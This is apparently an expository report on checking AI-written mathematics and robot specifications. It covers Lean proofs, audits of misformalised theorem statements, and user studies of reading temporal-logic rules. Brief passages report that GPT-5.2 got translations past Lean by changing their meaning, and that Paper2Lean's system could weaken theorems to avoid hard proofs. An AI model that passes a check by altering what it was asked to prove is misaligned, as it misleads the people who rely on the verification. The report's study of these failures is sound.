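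A checked proof helps the people trying to explain it, since they won't waste years explaining something false. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The fall of the theorem economy* wrote that sometimes just knowing a result is provable leads to a more enlightening proof. Records of the search may also help. In Buzzard's thread, Eric Vergo noted that an AI working in Lean leaves a record of every failed attempt, whereas people forget theirs and wipe their blackboards. Tao agreed that such records had sometimes been more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow worried that publishing all of them would make the argument hard to find.

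Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is everybody's main goal, because some mathematicians mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. Gowers shares the medallists' view that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered that repeatedly taking differences of successive squares, cubes or higher powers eventually gives a constant sequence, a fact that a finished proof from a machine would not have taught.

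The weak point in Nguyen's reply is that no one may do the rewriting. Bessis observes that mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves or formalises a theorem first, so after Math Inc.'s announcement there was little reward left for cleaning up. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the second response on Proofs and Prompts, blames this on universities and journals, which have rewarded output over understanding for decades. Someone will probably explain famous results, as happened within two days for the Riemann proof, but it is harder to see who would volunteer to explain the proof that a particular delivery robot is safe.

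Emily Riehl's proposal, which started Buzzard's thread, would require anyone who presents AI-written mathematics to supply both a readable text and a formal proof. Riehl meant this to be a higher standard than the one for human work, because a human proof usually comes with an author who can fill in missing steps.

### Formal proofs that help readers

Software can help explain proofs, but earlier attempts give reason for caution. Lara Alcock and Nicola Wilkinson's e-Proofs (2011) were narrated presentations with visual marks that linked each statement to the statements it relied on. Students liked them, but they did not improve comprehension. In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017), some students studied an e-Proof and others studied an ordinary written proof. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but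 the e-Proof group remembered less later. A second experiment suggested that this was because e-Proof users put less effort into reading when the commentary wasn't playing.

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets readers experiment with an ordinary written proof, with Lean running behind it. One of its theorems is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The reader chooses x with a slider, and the numbers appear beside each step. At x = 5, x² − 1 is 24. At x = 2 it is 3, which is prime, so the conclusion fails and the system marks the steps that no longer hold. The reader can also click on a claim to see which earlier steps it depends on.

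The system prepares a proof in four stages:

1. An AI coding agent writes a Lean proof that follows the written one, with a named claim for each intermediate result.
2. A language model matches the Lean steps to the written steps.
3. The agent records which facts Lean has available before and after each step. The differences show what the step used and what it added.
4. Lean runs the proof with x fixed at a particular value, so that "n = x² − 1" becomes "n = 3". The system puts these results into sentences that a language model has prepared with blanks.

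Kambhamettu and colleagues tested explorable proofs on 16 computer science undergraduates. Each student spent 15 minutes studying two related theorems with explorable proofs and 15 minutes studying another two with a written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot. The students then answered questions from memory. A graduate student who did not know which tool each student had used marked the answers from 0 to 3. The mean score was 2.59 with explorable proofs and 1.67 with the written proof and chatbot.

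In one question, users had to generalise the theorem that multiplying four consecutive whole numbers and adding 1 always gives a perfect square, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25. A typical chatbot user kept the "+ 1", while a typical explorable-proofs user saw that changing the gaps between the numbers changes the amount to add. With gaps of 2, that amount is 16, as in 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11².

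The students also described each proof in their own words. An experienced teacher compared the descriptions without knowing which tool the students had used, and preferred those given after using explorable proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. When students put scrambled proof steps back in order, they placed 59.0% correctly after using explorable proofs and 63.9% after using the chatbot, a difference well within chance. Remembering the order of a proof's steps may have little to do with understanding them.

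How much of the benefit came from Lean is unclear. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples with the new system but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions, so being able to try examples quickly may have mattered most. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that this speed came from running the formal proof. For theorems this simple, though, an ordinary program that did the arithmetic might have helped nearly as much.

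The study also differs from an audit. Fifteen of the 16 students had taken a course on proofs, every proof they studied was correct, and their task was to understand it, not to find errors. They took the test right away, so the study can't show whether the benefit would fade as it did with e-Proofs. The links between English and Lean can also fail. In a proof about odd numbers outside the study, the English version factorised n² − 1 while the Lean version replaced n with 2k + 1. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers might trust a wrong worked example more because a formal proof backs it.

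### Finding mistakes with LeanSide

The task in *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) was closer to an audit, because students had to find mistakes in their own proofs. Students in a university linear algebra course wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The LeanSide system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it, and translated the Lean back into English. Students could see how the system had interpreted each step and whether Lean had verified it. None of them knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof in it.

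In 23 sessions, the students submitted 137 proofs, counting revisions, and 56 were fully correct. The system almost never accepted a wrong step that it had translated faithfully, but it reported an error in 11 of the 56 correct proofs, often because its prover couldn't prove a valid step.

Translation was a bigger problem. Experts judged that LeanSide had changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%). When it mistranslated an incorrect step, it had often corrected the mistake. For instance, a student might leave out an operation and multiply two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean rejects such a statement as meaningless, so the AI translator would fix it without flagging the change, and Lean would verify the fixed version. ChatGPT had done the same with the faulty factorisation that Bastounis and colleagues gave it.

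The students caught most of these changes. Their judgments matched the experts' on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. They also agreed with the experts about 91% of the accurate feedback and 99% of the inaccurate feedback. Several times, a student discovered their own mistake by noticing that the verified step differed from the one they had written.

This is encouraging for people who can't read Lean, but the students had two advantages that an auditor reading somebody else's proof lacks. They had written the proofs themselves, so they knew what each step was supposed to mean, and the researchers kept asking them whether the translation was right. Even with these advantages, some students missed a mistranslation when the system had marked the step green, because they went straight to the steps with error messages.

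Lean's reasons for rejecting a step were often hard to use, even when given in English. Experts found that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps explained the mistake as a human colleague would, but only 3 of 13 messages about why a proof was incomplete did. Lean tends to fail on a small technical obligation when the student's mistake is in the larger idea. Still, nearly 60% of revisions led to progress.

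At the end of the sessions, Guo and colleagues gave students a five-minute introduction to Lean's notation and asked them to read the code for one of their own steps. Twenty of the 23 said it gave them no information they needed, though some trusted the system more because they knew the code was there. The other three learned something, all from the English comments in the code. One found that Lean had verified a step only because both sides of an equation came to zero, which was not the reason the student had in mind. Another found that a step was circular, because the prover had used the conclusion to prove it.

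## Checking that a formal theorem says what was meant

A mathematician who writes n − 5 ≥ 0 means that n is at least 5. In Lean, if n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), the same condition holds for every n. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers must return a natural number, so it stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0. Mathlib's documentation calls this 0 a "garbage value".

Suppose the delivery robot may move only when the nearest person is at least 5 metres away, and somebody writes the rule like this:

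```lean
def KeepsDistance (moving : Nat → Prop) (gap : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, moving t → gap t - 5 ≥ 0

theorem any_robot (moving : Nat → Prop) (gap : Nat → Nat) :
    KeepsDistance moving gap :=
  fun _ _ => Nat.zero_le _
```

Here `gap t` is the distance in whole metres at second `t`. The theorem assumes nothing about the robot, so it also covers one that drives into people. The kernel correctly accepts the theorem because the formal rule holds for every robot. Writing `gap t ≥ 5` would fix the rule.

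This does confuse people learning Lean. Thomas (2018), in *nat subtraction*, asked on Lean's forum about 5 − 6 giving 0. Homza (2022), in *confusing behavior of 'tauto'*, reported that Lean had proved a false statement, and two other users replied that the statement was true because subtraction stops at zero. Both newcomers asked because they had noticed something odd, but someone who reads the robot's rule and sees a familiar minus sign has no reason to ask.

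The robot's rule is a misformalisation, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one it should express. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean, sorts misformalisations by where the error is. The English statement may be clear but translated wrongly, as with the robot, it may leave out a detail that experts take for granted, or it may itself be wrong. For a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject, translation mistakes are the easiest to fix and mistakes in the English statement are the hardest.

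### Common kinds of misformalisation

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) read about 2,000 mismatched pairs of informal and formal statements and sorted the errors into 28 categories. Four broad kinds of error are enough to understand most of the audits published in 2026. The toy theorem "if n is at least 5, then n² is at least 25" can illustrate all four.

| Kind | A formal version | Effect |
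|---|---|---|
| Added hypothesis | If n ≥ 5 and n is even, then n² ≥ 25 | True, but leaves out odd numbers |
| Partial coverage | 5² ≥ 25, 6² ≥ 25 and 7² ≥ 25 | True, but leaves out everything from 8 up |
| Wrong edge case | If n ≥ 4, then n² ≥ 25 | False at n = 4 |
| Contradictory assumptions | If n ≥ 5 and n − 5 < 0, then n² ≥ 25 | True, but applies to no number |

The false version is probably the least dangerous, because it has no proof. Lean will accept proofs of the other three. The contradictory assumptions would also let Lean accept a proof that n² is 7.

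Software can catch some of these mistakes. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a review tool that deletes a hypothesis, runs the original proof again and searches for a counterexample. In one example, the theorem is that forcing a number into the range from `lo` to `hi` never gives a result above `hi`. The formal version adds the assumption that `lo` is at most `hi`. The proof still works without this assumption, so the reviewer rejects the theorem without needing to read the proof. If the proof had needed the assumption, though, the reviewer would have had to decide whether the English version implied it.

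Assumptions can also make a theorem trivial without contradicting each other. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a statistics project in Lean. The theorem is about random quantities that arrive one per round. Each should become known only after its round and should average zero given what people knew beforehand. The first Lean version required each quantity to be known before its round. A quantity that is already known can average zero only if it is zero, so the theorem applied only to sequences of zeros. The project's developers found the problem themselves and published a correction with "Fix vacuity" in its title.

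### AnnalsChallenge

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how often specialists make such mistakes. The dataset, AnnalsChallenge, contains Lean statements of the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. It omits the proofs so that others can supply them.

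Browning and colleagues took all 207 papers that the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026 and rated each from 1 to 5 for how hard its main theorem would be to state in Lean. A rating of 1 meant that Mathlib already had every definition they needed. They started with the easiest papers, so 36 of the 50 statements have a rating of 1 and none comes from the 74 papers rated 4 or 5.

A team of mathematicians from a range of fields, all of whom had worked with Lean before, wrote the statements by hand over ten months. They reviewed each statement in depth after writing it, looking for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and differences from the paper. When a paper's meaning was unclear, they asked its authors.

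They then had AI models audit every file three times, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol, then with Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked for subtle errors in the statement or in any definition behind it. It also encouraged the models to test special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof, which would suggest that the statement was wrong. People checked whatever the models reported:

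| Result of the AI audits | Statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Mistakes in the Lean version | 11 |
| Assumptions missing from the published paper | 7 |

At least 22% of the statements still contained a mistake after specialists had written and reviewed them, and these were mostly the easy ones. Browning and colleagues do not describe the 11 mistakes, so some may have been small. They corrected all 11 before release, and nobody has found another since. By 2 October 2026, Lean had accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are true, but some may still be weaker than intended.

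The gaps in the papers were nearly all trivial, but without the missing assumptions the printed theorems were false. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials fails when n is 2, so the Lean version requires n to be at least 3. A paper by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao leaves unstated the assumption that a certain set is not empty. Human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers, including one where the author had written "least" instead of "greatest".

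These repairs make the auditor's job harder. An auditor who compares Bhargava's theorem with the Lean version word by word will find an extra hypothesis, n ≥ 3, which looks just like the first error in the toy table. Only a reader who knows the subject, or who tests the case n = 2, can tell that the hypothesis corrects the theorem rather than weakening it.

### Counting fixes in FormalConjectures

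Browning and colleagues also report that DeepMind's FormalConjectures collection held 3,604 formalised statements on 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The ratio of fixes to statements is 14%, but this is not an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and one fix can repair a definition that several statements use. The fixes have accumulated since the project began, whereas the number of statements is from a single day. The count of fixes also leaves out undiscovered mistakes.

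*Formal Conjectures*, the paper about the collection, reports quite different figures, with 291 fixed misformalisations and 7,559 statements, which would make the ratio 4%. The statements include 2,994 supporting ones, such as tests of definitions. The paper also counts errors in the informal sources as misformalisations. For instance, after several attempts to formalise question 978 in a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems, mathematicians added conditions to the original question.

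A project whose maintainers look harder for mistakes will also have more fixes to count, so a neglected collection might be much worse despite having hardly any. In FormalConjectures, people with both Lean expertise and knowledge of the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The maintainers also run AlphaProof, DeepMind's automated prover, on the whole collection, and report that the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal misformalisations.

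### Two audits of AI-written statements

Contributors used AI tools for most recent submissions to FormalConjectures, and some other projects leave all the writing to AI. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns whole research papers into Lean, and tests it on 20 papers about mathematical optimisation. Lean accepted every proof. Four specialists then compared the statements with the papers, two per paper, and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The 21 failures were in seven papers, the worst of which had six unfaithful items out of 24.

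One severe misformalisation turned a remark about convergence into a tautology. The original paper remarks that if a function has a certain property, then the path of the system it describes converges in a strong sense. The Lean version assumes the property and concludes that the property holds, without mentioning the path. Its proof is just `id`, the Lean function that returns its input. An AI model whose only task was to compare meanings had approved the statement.

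Bai and colleagues reviewed their statements after the proofs were finished, because their system could add assumptions to a statement when repeated attempts to prove it failed. This helps when a paper has left out an assumption, but it also lets the system avoid a hard proof by weakening the theorem. Other projects review statements before proving them. *LeanMarathon* (2026) calls proving a valid theorem that isn't the intended one the "most expensive failure mode", because everything the system proves along the way is wasted. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that involved mathematicians from the design stage and kept the final statements in separate files from the proofs, so that a reviewer could read them without reading the agents' work. If agents can still edit statements while proving them, a project probably needs to review the statements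 both before and after.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, found far more mismatches. Their AI agent formalised part of a textbook on solving differential equations by computer, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. An AI judge then checked whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's version and vice versa. By this test, 42% of their own agent's statements differed in meaning from the textbook. The rates for two other AI-written projects were 25% and 18%.

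Two team members with Lean expertise regraded 20 of their own agent's statements. They agreed with all ten of the judge's approvals and eight of its ten objections. If that held for the rest, the true rate of faulty statements in their project would be nearer a third than 42%. In both disputed cases, the judge had misunderstood a Mathlib convention. For example, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant limits the size of all its powers, and the Lean definition takes that constant as an input. The judge treated this as an extra requirement, but it is common practice in Lean.

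The confirmed errors were all in code that had passed Lean's kernel, and they were easier to describe than to notice. One textbook definition introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. One theorem covers matrices of every size, but the agent proved it only for sizes 1 to 7. Several formal statements added hypotheses that aren't in the book.

The tenfold difference between Bai's and Meek's results does not measure how much more reliable Bai's system is. Bai's system used a newer model, had a library of background results for its subject, and repaired statements after each failed check. Bai's reviewers also accepted a statement if it was right in the context of the whole paper, whereas Meek's judge saw one statement with some surrounding text. For one of the two other projects, the judge mostly compared the Lean with English descriptions that the same AI system had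 written, so the 25% figure is weak evidence of fidelity to the original books.

### How far reviewers agree

All these figures depend on human judgement at some stage. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent that judgement is. They had several AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, then asked people to score a selection of the translations for faithfulness from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or 10 counted as faithful.

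On a random sample of 59 translations by one system, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91%. On 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected, they agreed on only 70% to 75%. Much of that agreement could have been chance, since Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.27. One reviewer accepted 22 of the 67 rejected translations from Zhang and colleagues' own system, and another accepted 8 of 62.

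The three reviewers gave scores of 10, 5 and 2 to the Lean translation of the claim that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In ordinary mathematics this is true because multiplying any matrix in the set by its inverse gives the identity. But some matrices have no inverse, and Mathlib defines the inverse of those as 0, much as it defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers. So the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses, although it doesn't contain the identity.

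Majorities of the reviewers also accepted at least three translations that Lean checks later showed to be unfaithful. One concerned the sum of a series. Textbooks add the terms in the order given, but Mathlib's `HasSum` requires the same total in any order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … therefore has a sum in the textbook sense but not in Mathlib's. Two of three reviewers and both AI judges missed this difference, which the name `HasSum` doesn't indicate.

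Zhang and colleagues also let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and try again. The number of translations that Lean accepted rose from 54 to 203, and the number that the AI judges also considered faithful rose from 45 to 127. Accepted translations that the judges did not consider faithful therefore rose from 9 to 76. In many of these, the model had presumably got the statement past Lean's check by changing what it meant.

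Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes on this material. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected a total of 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review by two other AI runs found real errors in only four of them. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the models may have seen these textbook statements in training, so the true error rates are unknown.

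Fewer errors also make each objection less likely to be justified. Suppose a reviewer, human or machine, catches 90% of wrong statements and wrongly objects to 10% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are wrong, the reviewer makes 340 objections and 270 are justified. If only 10 are wrong, the reviewer makes 108 objections and 9 are justified. Somebody then has to sort those 9 from the 99 false alarms, which takes at least as much skill as the first review.

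### Definitions outside the theorem

A reviewer can judge a textbook statement mostly from one page, but large projects spread the meaning of a theorem over many files. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from the mathematics that OpenAI published with Lean proofs. The formal theorem reads, in full, `theorem main : MainStatement`. To find out what has been proved, a reader must look up `MainStatement`, then every definition it uses, then every definition those use.

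Their tool, LeanTrace, collects these definitions automatically. It starts from the theorem and follows each reference, leaving out proofs and stopping when it reaches Mathlib. The result is a dependency graph, which shows which definitions rely on which others. In this example, the project files behind the theorem contain 4,550 declarations, of which the graph keeps 24.

The OpenAI paper claims to construct a two-dimensional shape made of triangles and edges with certain properties, but the formal theorem doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional. One of the 24 declarations defines the allowed shapes without limiting their dimension. Another mentions triangles, but it restricts only the moves for shrinking a loop on the shape. OpenAI's project notes disclose this omission. Even so, an AI reviewer with access to the whole project concentrated on details of the proof and reported that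 the theorem matched the paper.

Shen and colleagues used the tool in a preliminary review of 201 theorems from 173 OpenAI projects. An AI model did the review, mostly by comparing each theorem with the comments in the Lean files, which might themselves misdescribe the paper. The team gives no error rate. They have yet to collect human judgements or run an experiment comparing reviewers who have the graph with reviewers who have only the theorem or the whole project. So far, the only evidence that the graph helps is one worked example.

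This argument is plausible because the graph for a typical OpenAI theorem contains about 17 declarations from the project, which a person could read in an afternoon, although the largest graph has 1,041. But the graph only narrows down where to look. The reader still has to know what a two-dimensional complex is and recognise that the Lean definition allows other kinds. And because the graph doesn't expand Mathlib's own definitions, it would not have shown Zhang's reviewers the `HasSum` problem.

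### Who was able to do these audits

| Audit | Statements | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | 50 theorems from the *Annals* | Mathematicians with Lean experience, then AI models whose findings the team checked |
| *Formal Conjectures* | Every contribution to the collection | People with Lean expertise and knowledge of the subject, with AI help |
| Bai and colleagues | 494 items from 20 papers | Four experts in optimisation with experience of large Lean projects |
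| Meek and colleagues | 20 of the statements that an AI had judged | Two of the team, both with Lean expertise |
| Zhang and colleagues | 198 translations of textbook statements | Four people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science |
| Shen and colleagues | 201 theorems from OpenAI | An AI model |
| Qiu and colleagues | 197 statements from 18 Lean projects | An AI model, with a human annotator for uncertain cases |

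Most of the human reviewers knew both the mathematics and Lean, and the mistakes show why they needed to. A reader who knows series but not Mathlib will accept `HasSum`, and one who knows Lean but not the theory of polynomials may object to n ≥ 3. A mathematician and a Lean programmer working together might be able to do the same checks, and such pairs would be much easier to find than people with both skills, but none of these audits tried it. Zhang's reviewers were the closest to less specialised readers, and they disagreed a good deal even though they had graduate training and were judging textbook mathematics.

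No audit tested a non-specialist. The LeanSide students, who could not write Lean, come closest, but they checked English translations of steps they had written themselves.

A proper test would give the same statements to several groups: people who know only the subject, only Lean, both, or neither, and mixed pairs. Some statements would be faithful and others would contain known kinds of mistakes, some visible in the theorem and some hidden in a project's definitions or in Mathlib's conventions. Wherever possible, the researchers should settle the right answers with a Lean proof or a counterexample, given how often Zhang's majority went wrong.

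The score would have to measure accepting good statements separately from rejecting bad ones, because overall accuracy can hide a complete failure to reject bad statements. On the 494 items from Bai's papers, a reader who accepted everything would be right 95.7% of the time but catch none of the 21 mistakes. Asking readers to point to the mistake would also show whether they had found it or guessed.

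Finally, each group should do the task with and without help, such as an English translation, a dependency graph or a tool that deletes hypotheses. Some kinds of help might close most of the gap between specialists and everyone else. For example, someone who doesn't know Lean can understand the `lo ≤ hi` mistake once the tool has found it. Other kinds might make readers more confident without making them more accurate. To tell the difference, researchers would need to record how confident readers were and how long they took.

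## Checking a robot's rules written in temporal logic

None of the audits of Lean statements tested people who knew neither Lean nor the mathematics. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, came closer to such a test. Members of the public and a few specialists read rules in temporal logic and judged whether a robot that obeyed them would always do its job.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes several ways engineers get such rules. They can write the formula themselves, use structured English or a graphical tool that produces one, or have a language model translate ordinary English. Software can also learn a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. If the formula was translated by a language model or learned from examples, somebody still has to check that it means what people intended.

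The delivery robot's rule, `G (person → X still)`, used whole steps and yes-or-no facts. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds measurements and time intervals. Two of its operators are enough for most of what follows:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G[0,4] (speed ≤ 2)` | Always: the speed is at most 2 at every step from 0 to 4 |
| `F[0,10] (distance ≤ 1)` | Eventually: the distance is at most 1 at some step from 0 to 10 |

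*ReasonSTL* (2026) defines both through a third operator, "until". The formula `p U[a,b] q` holds at step k if q holds at some step between k + a and k + b, and p holds at every step from k until then. "Eventually q" is "true until q", because "true" always holds, and "always p" means that "not p" never happens in the interval. The interval is counted from the step where the formula applies, which matters when one operator is inside another. `G[0,10] F[0,3] charging` requires that at every step from 0 to 10 the robot is charging or will be within three steps, so it can constrain steps as late as 13.

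### A rule that looks safe

Suppose a robot plays a game on a small grid. It starts at S and has to reach the target T by step 10. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It loses if it is ever on or next to the opponent O, who doesn't move.

```
y = 2     S  .  .  .  T
y = 1     .  .  .  .  .
y = 0     .  .  O  .  .
```

      x = 0  1  2  3  4
```

Somebody writes this rule for it:

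`F[0,10] (x ≥ 4 ∧ y ≥ 2) ∧ G[0,4] (y ≥ 2)`

In English, the robot must reach the target by step 10, and it must stay in the top row from step 0 to step 4. The target is four squares away, so a robot that goes straight there arrives at step 4 without ever leaving the top row. But the rule also permits this path:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
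| Row (y) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The robot pauses at the middle of the top row, moves down at step 5 and loses, because it is now directly above the opponent. It has still obeyed both parts of the rule. The author assumed that the robot would hurry, but the formula doesn't require this. Replacing `G[0,4]` with `G[0,10]` fixes the problem.

A rule can also be too strict. If the author had written `F[0,3]` instead of `F[0,10]`, the robot would have to cover four squares in three steps. No path would satisfy the rule, so the robot would have no plan.

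A rule is therefore valid only if at least one path obeys it and every path that obeys it wins. Even this tiny game, with five choices at each of ten steps, has up to 5¹⁰ sequences of moves, or nearly 10 million, so a person has to reason about them in groups.

### How 62 people did

Siu and colleagues gave people this task using a game of capture the flag, in which a robot had to avoid opponents, reach a flag and bring it home. They recruited 62 adults from a public volunteer pool and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. They counted 13 as familiar with formal methods. The researchers lowered the self-ratings of participants who had overstated their familiarity, for instance by treating everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

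Participants learned the game and the notation, then answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 map-and-rule pairs from a set of 60, choosing whether the rule was valid, invalid because no path obeys it, or invalid because the robot could lose. The rules were 17 to 49 symbols long and came in three forms: the raw formula, an English version with indented lines, and a decision tree. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the highest score.

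The mean score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would have scored 33%. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, though the participants didn't know that proportion. A supervisor deciding which rules were safe to use would have learned little from the participants' answers.

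Participants tended to err by approving rules. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed the robot to lose, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Anyone who did this with the toy rule would find the straight path along the top row and approve the rule.

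Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference to the scores, and neither did the decision tree, although participants tended to prefer the English. Unfamiliar notation therefore can't be the whole problem. An English version of the toy rule still leaves the robot free to wander after step 4, and the reader still has to notice. (Some tools change more than the wording, such as the timeline drawings discussed in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026).)

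Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.279, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. So a supervisor couldn't have picked out the reliable answers by asking people how sure they were. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a similar problem with conditions in programs.

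### Claims that nobody had tested

Siu and colleagues also checked whether researchers who called temporal logic interpretable had evidence for the claim. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited relevant social science, but none built it into their methods, and none had anyone other than the authors try to interpret the output.

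This single search covered one database and would have missed papers that used other words. But the search terms should have favoured papers that took interpretability seriously, so the complete lack of tests is more striking. Siu told MIT News that hardly anyone had tested whether readers could make sense of the formulas. Siu thought researchers had confused whether a formula has a precise meaning with whether people can understand it.

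### Building examples before answering

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu (2024), tried to improve people's judgments by making them work through examples. This time the robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules, choosing only between valid and invalid.

One group only judged the rules. A second group had to draw three winning paths on the map before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". They were supposed to draw only paths that obeyed the rule, but nothing stopped them from breaking it. The third group had the same task, but their software rejected any path that broke the rule.

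| Group | Mean score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall mean was 65%. Every group did significantly better than a coin toss, but the differences between groups were well within what chance could produce. With fewer than 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points, but a gain that small would hardly justify doubling the time.

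The paths people drew help explain why the exercise did so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule. Some participants got the timing wrong by one step, and others ignored parts of the formula. But following the rule didn't guarantee a correct verdict. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely than people who answered correctly to have drawn paths that obeyed it.

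The toy rule shows how this can happen. A participant could draw the straight path along the top row, then one that waits a step before setting off, then one that waits two steps. The robot obeys the rule and wins on all three, so the participant answers "valid". Someone else could send the robot down towards the opponent at step 3 and answer "invalid". That answer is right, but the path breaks the rule, so it isn't a counterexample. A score based only on verdicts would still give the second participant credit.

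Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing examples may have focused people's attention on too small a part of what a rule allows. Asking for three winning paths seems especially likely to do this, since the danger is in the losing ones. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. With the toy rule, this naturally leads to asking what the robot can do after step 4.

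Whether a rule was valid had no significant effect on how often participants judged it correctly, so there was no evidence of acceptance bias this time. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect either, though only seven participants rated themselves above 3 out of 5. Participants were again about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The rise from 45% in Siu's experiment to 65% in Hurley's doesn't show progress, because Siu's participants chose among three answers and Hurley's between two. Guessing would have produced 33% and 50% respectively. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, Siu's participants reached 18% and Hurley's reached 30%. Even these adjusted figures aren't comparable. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, for example by spending less than a minute on each question, which probably raised the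 average. The rules in Hurley's experiment were also longer, at 43 to 97 symbols, and the game was different.

### Readers with training

Most people in both experiments were new to formal logic. Several other studies tested readers who had at least some training, though on easier tasks.

In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) studied computer scientists who knew Z, a notation for describing software with set theory and logic. They often made the same errors with formal statements that people make with ordinary language. One such error is matching bias, in which people pay attention to cases that mention the same things as the rule, whether or not those cases matter. With the delivery robot, readers might look only at moments when a person is in front, and overlook what they can infer when the robot is moving. If the robot is moving at second 5 and has obeyed the rule, nobody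 was in front of it at second 4.

Siu and colleagues report that, in this work, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Readers also reasoned less strictly when a specification mentioned real things, because they brought in what they knew about those things. This is worrying for robot rules, which are nearly always about real things.

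Students can do quite well on simple questions. In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. They correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols and 79% of those about "if … then" statements, but 66% when one such statement contained another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose conditions didn't cover every situation. That last task is the closest of the three to spotting the gap after step 4, since the reader has to notice something the specification leaves out.

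For linear temporal logic, the version without measurements or numbered intervals, the best evidence comes from a project that began when two of its members heard a roboticist introduce the logic at a research colloquium. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. In a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested 24 people, most of them attending a specialist symposium on a version of the logic for sequences that end.

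| Readers | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
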